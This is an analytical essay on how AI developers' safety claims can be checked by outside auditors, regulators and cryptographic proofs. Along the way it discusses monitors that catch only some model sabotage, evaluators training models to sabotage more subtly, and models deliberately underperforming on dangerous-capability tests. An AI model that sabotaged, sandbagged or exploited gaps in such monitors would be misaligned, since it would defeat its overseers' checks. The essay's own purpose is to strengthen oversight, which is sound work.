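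The government's first response was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). After the two sides agreed on a narrower request, the government still refused on 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the government's grounds for each group of records.

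| Records withheld | Pages | Commercial ground | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | None | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | None | The same privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming their trusted partners | 46 | Confidential customer lists | National security; the 2015 law |

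The government claims commercial secrecy under Exemption 4 for most of the pages, but not for any of the framework's own text. The claim looks fairly strong, since customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information. But it covers only the partners' names, so Exemption 4 would not stop the government from publishing the rules it uses to test models.

The other grounds are harder to judge from outside. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but courts usually defer to the government about what would be dangerous to release. The privilege for internal advice looks weaker, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide the rules they apply, and officials had shown a draft to outside companies. The government could reply that the text of 31 July was only a draft, or rely on the separate privilege for presidential communications.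 By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the President to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

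Some criteria might be sensitive, because an attacker could learn what to look for from a list of the abilities that worry the government. It is much harder to see why all seven pages would be sensitive. While the whole framework stays secret, a developer that says its model went through federal testing is asking the public to rely on delegated verification without knowing what the government checked. If the developer took part under a contract with secrecy terms, SB 53's exception for federal contracts might let it leave the results out of its California report. No public information shows whether such contracts exist.

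### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who sees everything | Who must justify secrecy | Who decides | When secrecy ends | Can safety override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Nobody outside the developer has a routine right to | The developer, in the published document | The developer, unless the Attorney General sues | No set date | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | As in California, unless the new office requires full texts | The developer, in the published document | The developer, unless the Attorney General sues | No set date | No |
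| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office can request nearly everything | Nobody, for most omissions from public summaries | The developer for its summaries; the Commission for requests | No set date | Possibly, if somebody requests a document |
| EU medicines rules | The regulator sees the full clinical reports | The company, for each passage | The regulator, then the courts | No set date for accepted redactions | Yes, for clinical trial data |
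| US chemicals law (TSCA) | EPA | The company, for many claims | EPA, then the courts | After ten years for many claims, unless extended | Yes |
| Protective orders, New Jersey | The defence's lawyers and experts see what the judge allows | The defendant must first show a need for the material | A judge | When the judge lifts the order | The judge considers fairness to the defendant instead |
| EU right to an explanation (GDPR) | The authority or court sees the disputed information | The company | The authority or court | No set date | The person's interests can outweigh secrecy |

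In every row of the table except those for California and New York, somebody other than the secret's owner can routinely examine the disputed evidence. The two states have some reason for caution, because an office that held every leading developer's unredacted safety documents would be an attractive target for spies, and California's emergency office has little experience in judging trade secrets. But a state could reduce the risk of spying by inspecting documents at the developer's premises instead of keeping copies. New York's new office could try this without another vote in the legislature, because it can make rules that require extra reporting by developers.

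## Confidential review by trusted outsiders

Regulators and defence experts can examine a company's confidential evidence because a law or a court order lets them. Several proposals would give a few private experts a similar role with AI developers. These experts would see the secrets and share only their conclusions with everyone else. The value of those conclusions depends on what the experts could see and whether the company could influence what they wrote.

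### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that cover whole companies. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check the company's claims about each risk and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

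The faulty monitor shows why a narrower audit might mislead. Suppose the developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of a model's sabotage attempts, but it catches only 80%. An auditor who tested only the monitor could find the true rate and still not discover that half of the company's AI agents run without it.

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much auditors have to take on trust. Applied to the 95% claim, they might work like this:

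| Level | Reliance on the company | What auditors could say about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy; the audit mostly concerns one system | Whether the developer's tests, as the developer describes them, support the figure |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and a view of risks across the company | Whether the tests resembled real sabotage, and which agents the monitor covered |
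| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Whether the figure holds in records that the auditors verified themselves |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception | That nobody hid missed attempts or altered the logs |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include access to a model's internals, training processes, how computing power is allocated, governance records and interviews with staff. METR had much of this access in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but the assessment covered one question, and Anthropic could decline requests.

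To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and choose their own measures. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between the industry and auditing. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Each report would give the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version. A finding would lapse automatically once its stated assumptions no longer held. For example, if the developer retrained the model that the monitor watches, the 95% figure would not be valid until somebody tested it again.

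### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model but does not define "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, which they interpret as matching the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

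At AL1, evaluators query the model, may read its written reasoning, and receive minimal information about it. They could show that the model attempts sabotage in a staged task, but they could not tell whether the monitor detected the attempt unless the developer shared the alerts. This level might suit a minor update.

AL2 adds access to some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and to substantial information, which could include the developer's own results. For the 95% claim, evaluators could rerun the developer's test and check whether its sabotage attempts were unrealistically crude. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually rerun only tests whose results raise concerns, such as surprising results or ones close to a threshold. That saves time, but assessors would miss a comfortable score that came from an easy test.

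AL3 gives full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it. Evaluators could train the model to sabotage more subtly and measure how often the monitor still catches it. The result would be a better guide to next year's models than the developer's figure. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for step changes in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

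Time matters as much as access. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluators have had more than 20 business days. A few days might be enough to rerun a test, but hardly enough to train a model to be a convincing saboteur.

These access levels are for testing what a model can do, so even AL3 would not let a reviewer check whether the monitor was running last June. A developer could therefore offer the deepest access to its model and still fall short of AAL-2.

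### What Congress and the White House would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside review compulsory. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill provides for two kinds of review, and the largest developers would need both.

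| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and practices adequate, including for internal use? |
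| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

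A licensed verifier would send its report simultaneously to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The developer could not veto the report, whereas Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review in October. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. It would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend use of the model.

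The bill is less clear about how much of the yearly audit officials would see. One clause entitles them to a redacted copy on request, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary the unredacted text of anything it redacts.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill because it licenses organisations to judge whether a framework is adequate instead of writing technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft.

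The White House has chosen a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they function, and a committee of its board will evaluate the auditors' reports. The agreement also states that it may make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

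In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set no date for publishing an audit. An auditor could therefore discover the monitor's true miss rate and tell the board without readers of the 95% claim ever learning it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

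### What it costs to protect the secrets

Evaluators with deep access could do damage. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's word probabilities may work out parts of its architecture, and that someone who can fine-tune the model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them. Other industries have safeguards against such risks, but some of them make the review worse.

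Secure reading rooms are probably the best compromise. Evaluators read sensitive documents on the company's premises and take no copies away. This restriction does little harm if they can still do calculations and return to them later. But the FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking in the yearly audit, and without a record of the figures, an auditor cannot ask a colleague to check the arithmetic. Auditors could instead leave their notes in the room, locked away from the developer's staff.

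Observers make a review less independent because staff may hold back in front of them, but they can also keep evaluators away from systems outside the agreed scope. Automatic records of which files each evaluator opened would catch most improper browsing without anyone sitting in on conversations. Those records would also show the developer what the evaluators suspect, so a third party should hold them and release them only to investigate a leak.

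Banning evaluators from working for a rival company protects the know-how they remember, which a locked room or a file record cannot do. But it also keeps them from gaining the expertise that comes from comparing companies. A gap of a few months between companies would limit that expertise less than a permanent ban. AI moves fast enough that much of what an evaluator remembers might lose its commercial value in that time.

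Financial auditors work under a professional duty of confidentiality. A large firm can audit competing companies, using separate teams, and American accountants who reveal a client's confidential information without permission risk professional discipline. AI evaluators have no professional body that could expel them, although the accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose might create one. Confidentiality also needs exceptions. American law requires the auditor of a listed company to report serious illegal acts to its board and, if the company fails to act, ultimately to the securities regulator. The 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act would serve a similar purpose for AI.

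Evaluators who leak secrets can already face claims under trade secret law and their NDAs. Heavier penalties would probably achieve little, because a leading training method might be worth more than any non-profit could pay. They could also deter small evaluators and leave the work to large consultancies. A fairer contract would cap liability for accidental leaks if the evaluator followed the agreed security rules, and leave it uncapped for deliberate ones. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers broad immunity if a model they assessed contributes to a catastrophe, but that immunity does not cover leaks.

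### Who chooses, who pays and who is qualified

Under both the accord and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own reviewer. The bill bars developers from basing an auditor's fee on the result of a compliance audit, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer because it will want to be hired again the next year.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random half of the factories in an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the readings taken again. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. It also relied on measuring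 the same chimney twice, and nobody has an equally simple way to recheck a judgement about catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licences instead. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, perhaps too many.

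There may not be enough good reviewers for any of these schemes. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic. They argue that evaluators, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that the missing part is a system that requires and rewards independent work. But they also say that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the developers.

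Both views may be right at different scales. METR and Apollo have each assigned six people to a single developer. Putting a team of that size at each of the six companies in the accord would take 36 people, and adding a second team to check each verdict would bring the total to 72. That is a tiny number for a profession, but few people have the skills and are also free of ties to a developer. Bans on working for rivals would also stop them from covering more than one company. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

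### A neutral redaction reviewer

A developer with a redaction right judges its own case, and the evaluator can only complain afterwards. A neutral redaction reviewer would read the full report, hear from both sides and decide two things about each disputed passage: whether it is really secret, and whether readers need it to judge the conclusion. "Secret" here would include information that is dangerous to publish. The report on the monitor might come out like this:

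| | Readers need it | Readers don't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not secret** | Publish the miss rate | Publish the test schedule, since there is no ground for withholding it |
| **Secret** | Find a substitute for the logs of missed attempts | Redact the monitor's design |

The logs are the difficult case, because an attacker could learn from them but readers need to know what the monitor misses. The reviewer could ask for a substitute, such as a statement that most of the missed attempts involved small changes to code. For commercial figures, a range might be enough. If no substitute worked, the reviewer could allow the redaction but state publicly that readers lack information they need. METR already makes such statements about its own reports, but they would be more credible from someone who had not written the report.

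The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full text in private. The Under Secretary considers whether the redaction is reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret, security or another listed interest, so a genuine secret stays hidden however much readers need the information. Journalists, researchers and the verifier have no right to ask for a review, though the verifier could refer a violation to the Attorney General.

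A developer and an evaluator could name a reviewer in their contract without waiting for a law, as businesses name arbitrators, with the developer paying the fee in advance. A reviewer who depends on repeat business might favour developers, so it would be better to draw the name at random from a panel that both sides accept.

A levy on all large developers would be safer still. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It is funded mainly by fees on those companies, and the securities regulator appoints its members. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit to oversee AI auditors, and it could also run the panel of redaction reviewers. A government official such as the Under Secretary would have more power, but might favour secrecy to keep American companies ahead of foreign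 ones.

The workload looks manageable. Six developers under the FRONTIER Act would produce at least 18 reports a year (one audit and two assessments each). Each review would need a trade secrets lawyer and someone who understands how developers train models, and who would come from the same small pool as the evaluators. The larger danger is that developers who cannot control redactions will show evaluators less. A redaction reviewer would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access like the one in the bill.

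### Can a verdict replace public evidence?

Even a well-protected, honest and properly paid reviewer may be unable to give a reliable answer. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is so unsettled. There is no accepted method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. And no company has published claims that cover all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm everything a company says and still know little about the danger. In Cotra's view, the field needs much more evidence, from investigators who behave like scientists and publish enough for others to dispute their conclusions.

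Public evidence, unlike a confidential verdict, would also help developers learn from each other. Cotra says that developers learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. An engineer could copy a good monitor from a detailed report but not from a certificate. Publication would also bring in scientists who might want quite different safety standards, because they stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain far less than company staff from moving fast.

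The main reply is that some evidence will never be public, as Cotra accepts, so the only possible outside check on it is by trusted reviewers who see it in confidence.

The reply is convincing for questions of fact. A competent and honest person can find out and report whether the monitor was running on a particular day, or whether the company counted every missed attempt. The reply is much less convincing for judgements about overall risk, which verifiers would make under the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two experts could read the same files and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the other was possible.

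Relying on an outside reviewer is not always better than having no review. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and some investors might have been better off if there had been no audit and they had been more suspicious. Similarly, an AI developer with a favourable verdict from a respected reviewer could go ahead with something it would otherwise have had to defend in public.

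This danger would be smaller if two teams studied the confidential evidence separately and both published their conclusions, as the two teams that YODA commissioned did with Medtronic's trial data. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, though it does not require another organisation to do it. Readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion that both teams reached, although the teams could share the same mistaken assumptions. Any disagreement would show readers that the question was still open.

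## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

Every kind of review described so far requires someone to see the confidential evidence, and readers have to trust that person. Cryptography and secure hardware can establish some facts about a model without anyone outside the developer seeing its weights. These methods work only for exact statements, such as "the model with this fingerprint answered 312 of these 1,000 questions correctly".

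### A fingerprint of the weights

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer takes the weights *w*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

*C* = *H*(*w*, *r*).

Here *H* is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. After publishing *C*, the developer therefore cannot pass off another model as the committed one.

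The random number *r* prevents others from guessing the committed value. If a developer committed to its monitor's miss rate, as a whole percentage, without including *r*, anyone could compute the strings for all 101 possible values and see which one matched. With *r* included, they would also need to know *r*, which is too long to guess.

Opening a commitment usually means revealing *w* and *r* so that anyone can recompute *C*. A developer with secret weights won't do this, but it can use zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware to show that a result came from the committed model.

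A commitment covers only what the developer puts into it. A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt and the filters around it, so the committed file should include these. A developer could also commit to five versions of a model and later mention only the one that did best on a safety test, unless it has to list all its commitments publicly.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

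A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a language model, the statement might be: "I know weights *w* and a number *r* that give the published string *C*, and running *w* on this prompt produces this answer." One common method works roughly as follows:

1. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate number in the calculation.
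2. It expands this record into a longer table with an error-correcting code, and commits to the table.
3. The checker picks some places in the table at random, and the developer reveals the numbers there.
4. The checker tests whether those numbers fit together as they would in a correct calculation.

The expansion makes a small number of checks enough. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and similarly, two different polynomials of degree below 1,000 agree in at most 999 places. If the record has 1,000 numbers, the developer treats them as points on such a polynomial and calculates 2,000 points on it. Changing even one number in the record would change at least 1,001 of those 2,000 points. Each random check would then have a better than even chance of hitting a changed point, and the chance of 30 checks all missing would be less than one in a billion.

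Random numbers mixed into the table stop the revealed values from disclosing the weights. The checker doesn't have to be present. The developer can hash the committed table and use the result to decide which places to reveal, so it can't choose convenient ones. The proof is then a self-contained file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a compact proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

The method can also prove a model's test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2024) combined proofs of individual answers into a proof that a model with private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness measure on a public dataset. A customer could later check that a new answer came from the same model. Most of the models tested were tiny compared with commercial ones, because proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing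 it.

### What proofs cost now

Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that in 2024 the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single run of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally and infeasible for large models.

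On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving that a reply came from a committed model. Anthropic developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). The work of proving grows with the number of parameters used per token rather than the total.

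*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds without access to the weights. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

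The speed of 110 tokens a second applies to batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single request runs at about 17 tokens a second, or about a minute per 1,000 tokens. Before FlashProve, only one system had proved this model's output, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). This is a very large improvement, even if the hardware differed.

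By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model considers most likely to come next, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Most chatbots pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. It also can't detect whether a provider cut a reply short.

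FlashProve's proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Chips usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of users. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model. Solberg notes that this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A company could serve the whole-number version to its customers, with some loss of accuracy, or acknowledge that the proof applies only to a close copy of the model they use.

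Solberg's Sable and Song's FlashProve-Next each fix some of these problems and have others.

| System | Largest model in a full demonstration | What one proof covers | Computing time compared with normal use | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | About 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply, including random choices and where it stops, in a text of up to 16,384 tokens | 41 to 50 times | No |
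| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | A random sample of the calculations that the company really ran | About 103 times | By design, though the security proof for the newest version is incomplete |

Sable costs about six cents for a 4,096-token request, but about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's secret weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's general architecture. That could be a problem for Anthropic, which withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team.

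Anthropic wrote computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Letting a protected chip run the test

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the model from the evaluator, but in the systems above the developer needs to see the evaluator's questions to run the model and produce the proof. The evaluator may not want to hand over questions about biological weapons, and a developer that has seen the questions, whatever their subject, can train its next model on them.

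Secure hardware can hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip and vouches for it with a certificate. The chip encrypts its working memory so that the owner of the machine can't simply read it. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with its key, producing a report called a hardware attestation. The developer and evaluator compare the hash with that of a program they have both read. If the two match, each sends an encrypted file that only this program on this chip can open.

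*Attestable Audits*, by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025), proposes using such chips for safety tests when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and let outsiders verify the results. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protection reduced the chip's output by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

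Protected chips could also allow deeper tests than asking a model questions. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but considered this unfeasible in 2025. For remote work, they describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. An evaluator could fine-tune the model inside the protected area, or search it for a backdoor, and take away only the finding. Tlaie and Farrell would combine secure hardware with limits on what the results can reveal, checks on inputs and outputs, and NDAs.

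### One test from commitment to result

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers fewer than 40% of a set of hazardous laboratory questions correctly. An evaluator has 1,000 such questions, each with four possible answers, and wants to keep them secret. The test could go as follows:

1. The developer publishes *C*, its commitment to the weights and the system prompt.
2. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the questions and the correct answers. Because the developer has already committed, it can't adjust the model to suit the questions, and the evaluator can't change the questions after seeing the score.
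3. The two agree on a short test program and publish it with its hash.
4. A protected chip loads the program and produces a hardware attestation. Both sides check it and send their encrypted files.
5. The program recalculates both commitments and stops if either fails to match.
6. It puts the 1,000 questions to the model and counts the correct answers. Suppose there are 312.
7. The chip signs a statement containing the two commitments, the program's hash and the number 312, and then deletes the files.
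8. The evaluator publishes the signed statement.

Any reader can now check the signature and verify that the model scored 31.2%, which is below 40% and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody outside the developer has seen the weights, and the developer has not seen the questions. Readers can't judge whether the questions were any good, so they have to take the evaluator's word or rely on other experts who have read them in confidence.

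The developer could use FlashProve instead if the questions were not secret. FlashProve normally checks a single token, which suits questions whose answers are single letters. If each question ran to the full 1,024 tokens, 1,000 of them would fill 42 batches and take about 2.6 hours on one H100. To check every answer, a reader would have to download about 19 gigabytes and wait nearly five hours, which is inconvenient but well within the means of a university or a newspaper. Using a whole-number version of the model would matter more if the score were close to the threshold. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number versions of two models lost 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points on a standard multiple-choice test. FlashProve reports no such comparison.

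### Checking a sample of records

Much of the evidence behind a safety claim consists of records, not answers from a model. A developer might hold a million records showing what its monitor did during a year. It can commit to all of them at once, then later reveal any one record and prove that the record belonged to the original set. An outsider picks some at random and checks them against other evidence.

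If 1% of the records are false, a single random check has a 99% chance of hitting a true one. The chance that 300 checks all hit true records is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The result depends heavily on how many records are false, and hardly at all on the total number, as long as that is much larger than 300.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
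|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | Nearly all of them |

Spot checks are good at exposing sloppy or widely falsified records, but they are likely to miss a single altered entry. In a zero-knowledge proof, the expansion step turns one wrong number into a thousand wrong points, but ordinary records don't have this protection. This weakness matters for catastrophic risk because one hidden incident may be more important than all the other records together.

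The calculation also assumes that the developer committed to the data before the outsider made the selection, that the selection was random, and that a checker can recognise a false record. A developer that could secretly redraw the sample would escape detection about one time in 20, so it could expect a clean result after about 20 attempts. Song's system chooses its samples by hashing the committed data, so a provider could repeatedly try slightly different data. The system therefore uses enough checks to keep the chance of successful cheating below about one in a trillion, even after 2^64 attempts.

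Sampling also reduces the computation needed to prove a model's calculations cryptographically. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that full proofs require too much computation from the company producing them. But sampling weakens the guarantee. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the measured work on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings take longer because they need more checks.

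### Broken chips and leaking results

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics and correct code, while a hardware attestation also depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's physical security. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on a server's memory and extract signing keys from Intel chips. They showed that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Anyone with such a key can sign a result for a test that never took place, and the signature will look genuine.

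Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against a determined attacker with physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection the manufacturer declares for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap in a safety test, because the machine will often be in the data centre of the developer whose model is being tested. Using a neutral site would help, as would running the same test on chips from two manufacturers. The evaluator could also ask for zero-knowledge proofs of a few dozen randomly chosen answers, then retire those questions.

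Even when the chip is secure, test results can leak secrets. A test program could be written to disguise parts of the model as answers. A thousand answers with four options each can carry 2,000 bits, enough for about 250 characters of a system prompt but far fewer than the 1.6 trillion bits of Maverick's weights in their 4-bit form. If the program reports only the number of correct answers, it releases at most 10 bits. The risk of a leak is a good reason to publish only the total, and for both sides to read the program before they send anything.

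Repeated tests reveal more information about the model. If an evaluator removes one question, runs the test again and sees the total fall from 312 to 311, the evaluator knows the model answered that question correctly. Tlaie and Farrell list differential privacy among their safeguards, which here would mean adding a small random error to each total to hide the effect of any one question. An error of 20 questions would make little difference to the result for a model that scored 312 when the limit is 400, but it could change the verdict on one that scored 390. Capping the number of tests would avoid this problem but would also limit what evaluators can find out.

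Song points out that if an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof because of how the hidden calculation turned out, each failure reveals a little about that calculation.

### What a valid proof leaves open

In the worked example, readers can be confident that the committed model scored 312, but not that it is safe. A multiple-choice test might measure textbook knowledge, while the real danger is that the model can guide a beginner through an experiment that keeps going wrong. The same problem affects calculations about a company's progress. Anthropic could in principle prove that a published formula, applied to its secret data, gives a particular speed-up. But METR's estimates depended heavily on the assumptions behind them, and no proof can show which assumptions are right.

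The model may also have been capable of a higher score. Most developers want a high score on an ordinary benchmark, so they have good reason to test the model at its best. For a dangerous ability they want a low score, which they can easily get by giving the model a poor prompt, no tools or too little time to reason. A model might also underperform deliberately. The signed statement would still be valid in either case. The best remedy is to let the evaluator choose the prompts and tools and fine-tune the model inside the protected chip. Even then, a low score would show only that this evaluator failed to get a higher one.

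The committed model might not be the one in use either. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, because an auditor could tell whether a company had modified the model since its evaluation. A provider would have to prove that the committed model produced its live replies as well as its test answers. With FlashProve, proving every reply would multiply the computation needed by more than 70, but proving one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9%. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it could use the committed model only for those. Replies in conversations longer than 1,024 tokens, which include most work by AI agents, cannot yet be proved.

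A model that a company uses only internally is harder to check, because no outsider receives its replies. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that chips are serving approved models, which might help enforce a slowdown in AI development. However, Song observes that a valid proof shows only that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, not which chip did it. Song also cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a model that looks large but contains mostly trivial weights. The provider can then produce valid proofs with much less computing than the model's size implies, and could use the remaining capacity for something else.

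Finally, a commitment proves that nobody has changed the records since the developer made it, but not that the records were complete. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, a log of the filters' decisions on customers' chats could have been accurate, and 300 random checks of it would not have revealed the contractors' unfiltered chats. Numbering every record would reveal later deletions. To find chats that never entered the log, a checker would need a second source that the safety team doesn't control, such as billing data or the contractors' accounts of what the model told them.
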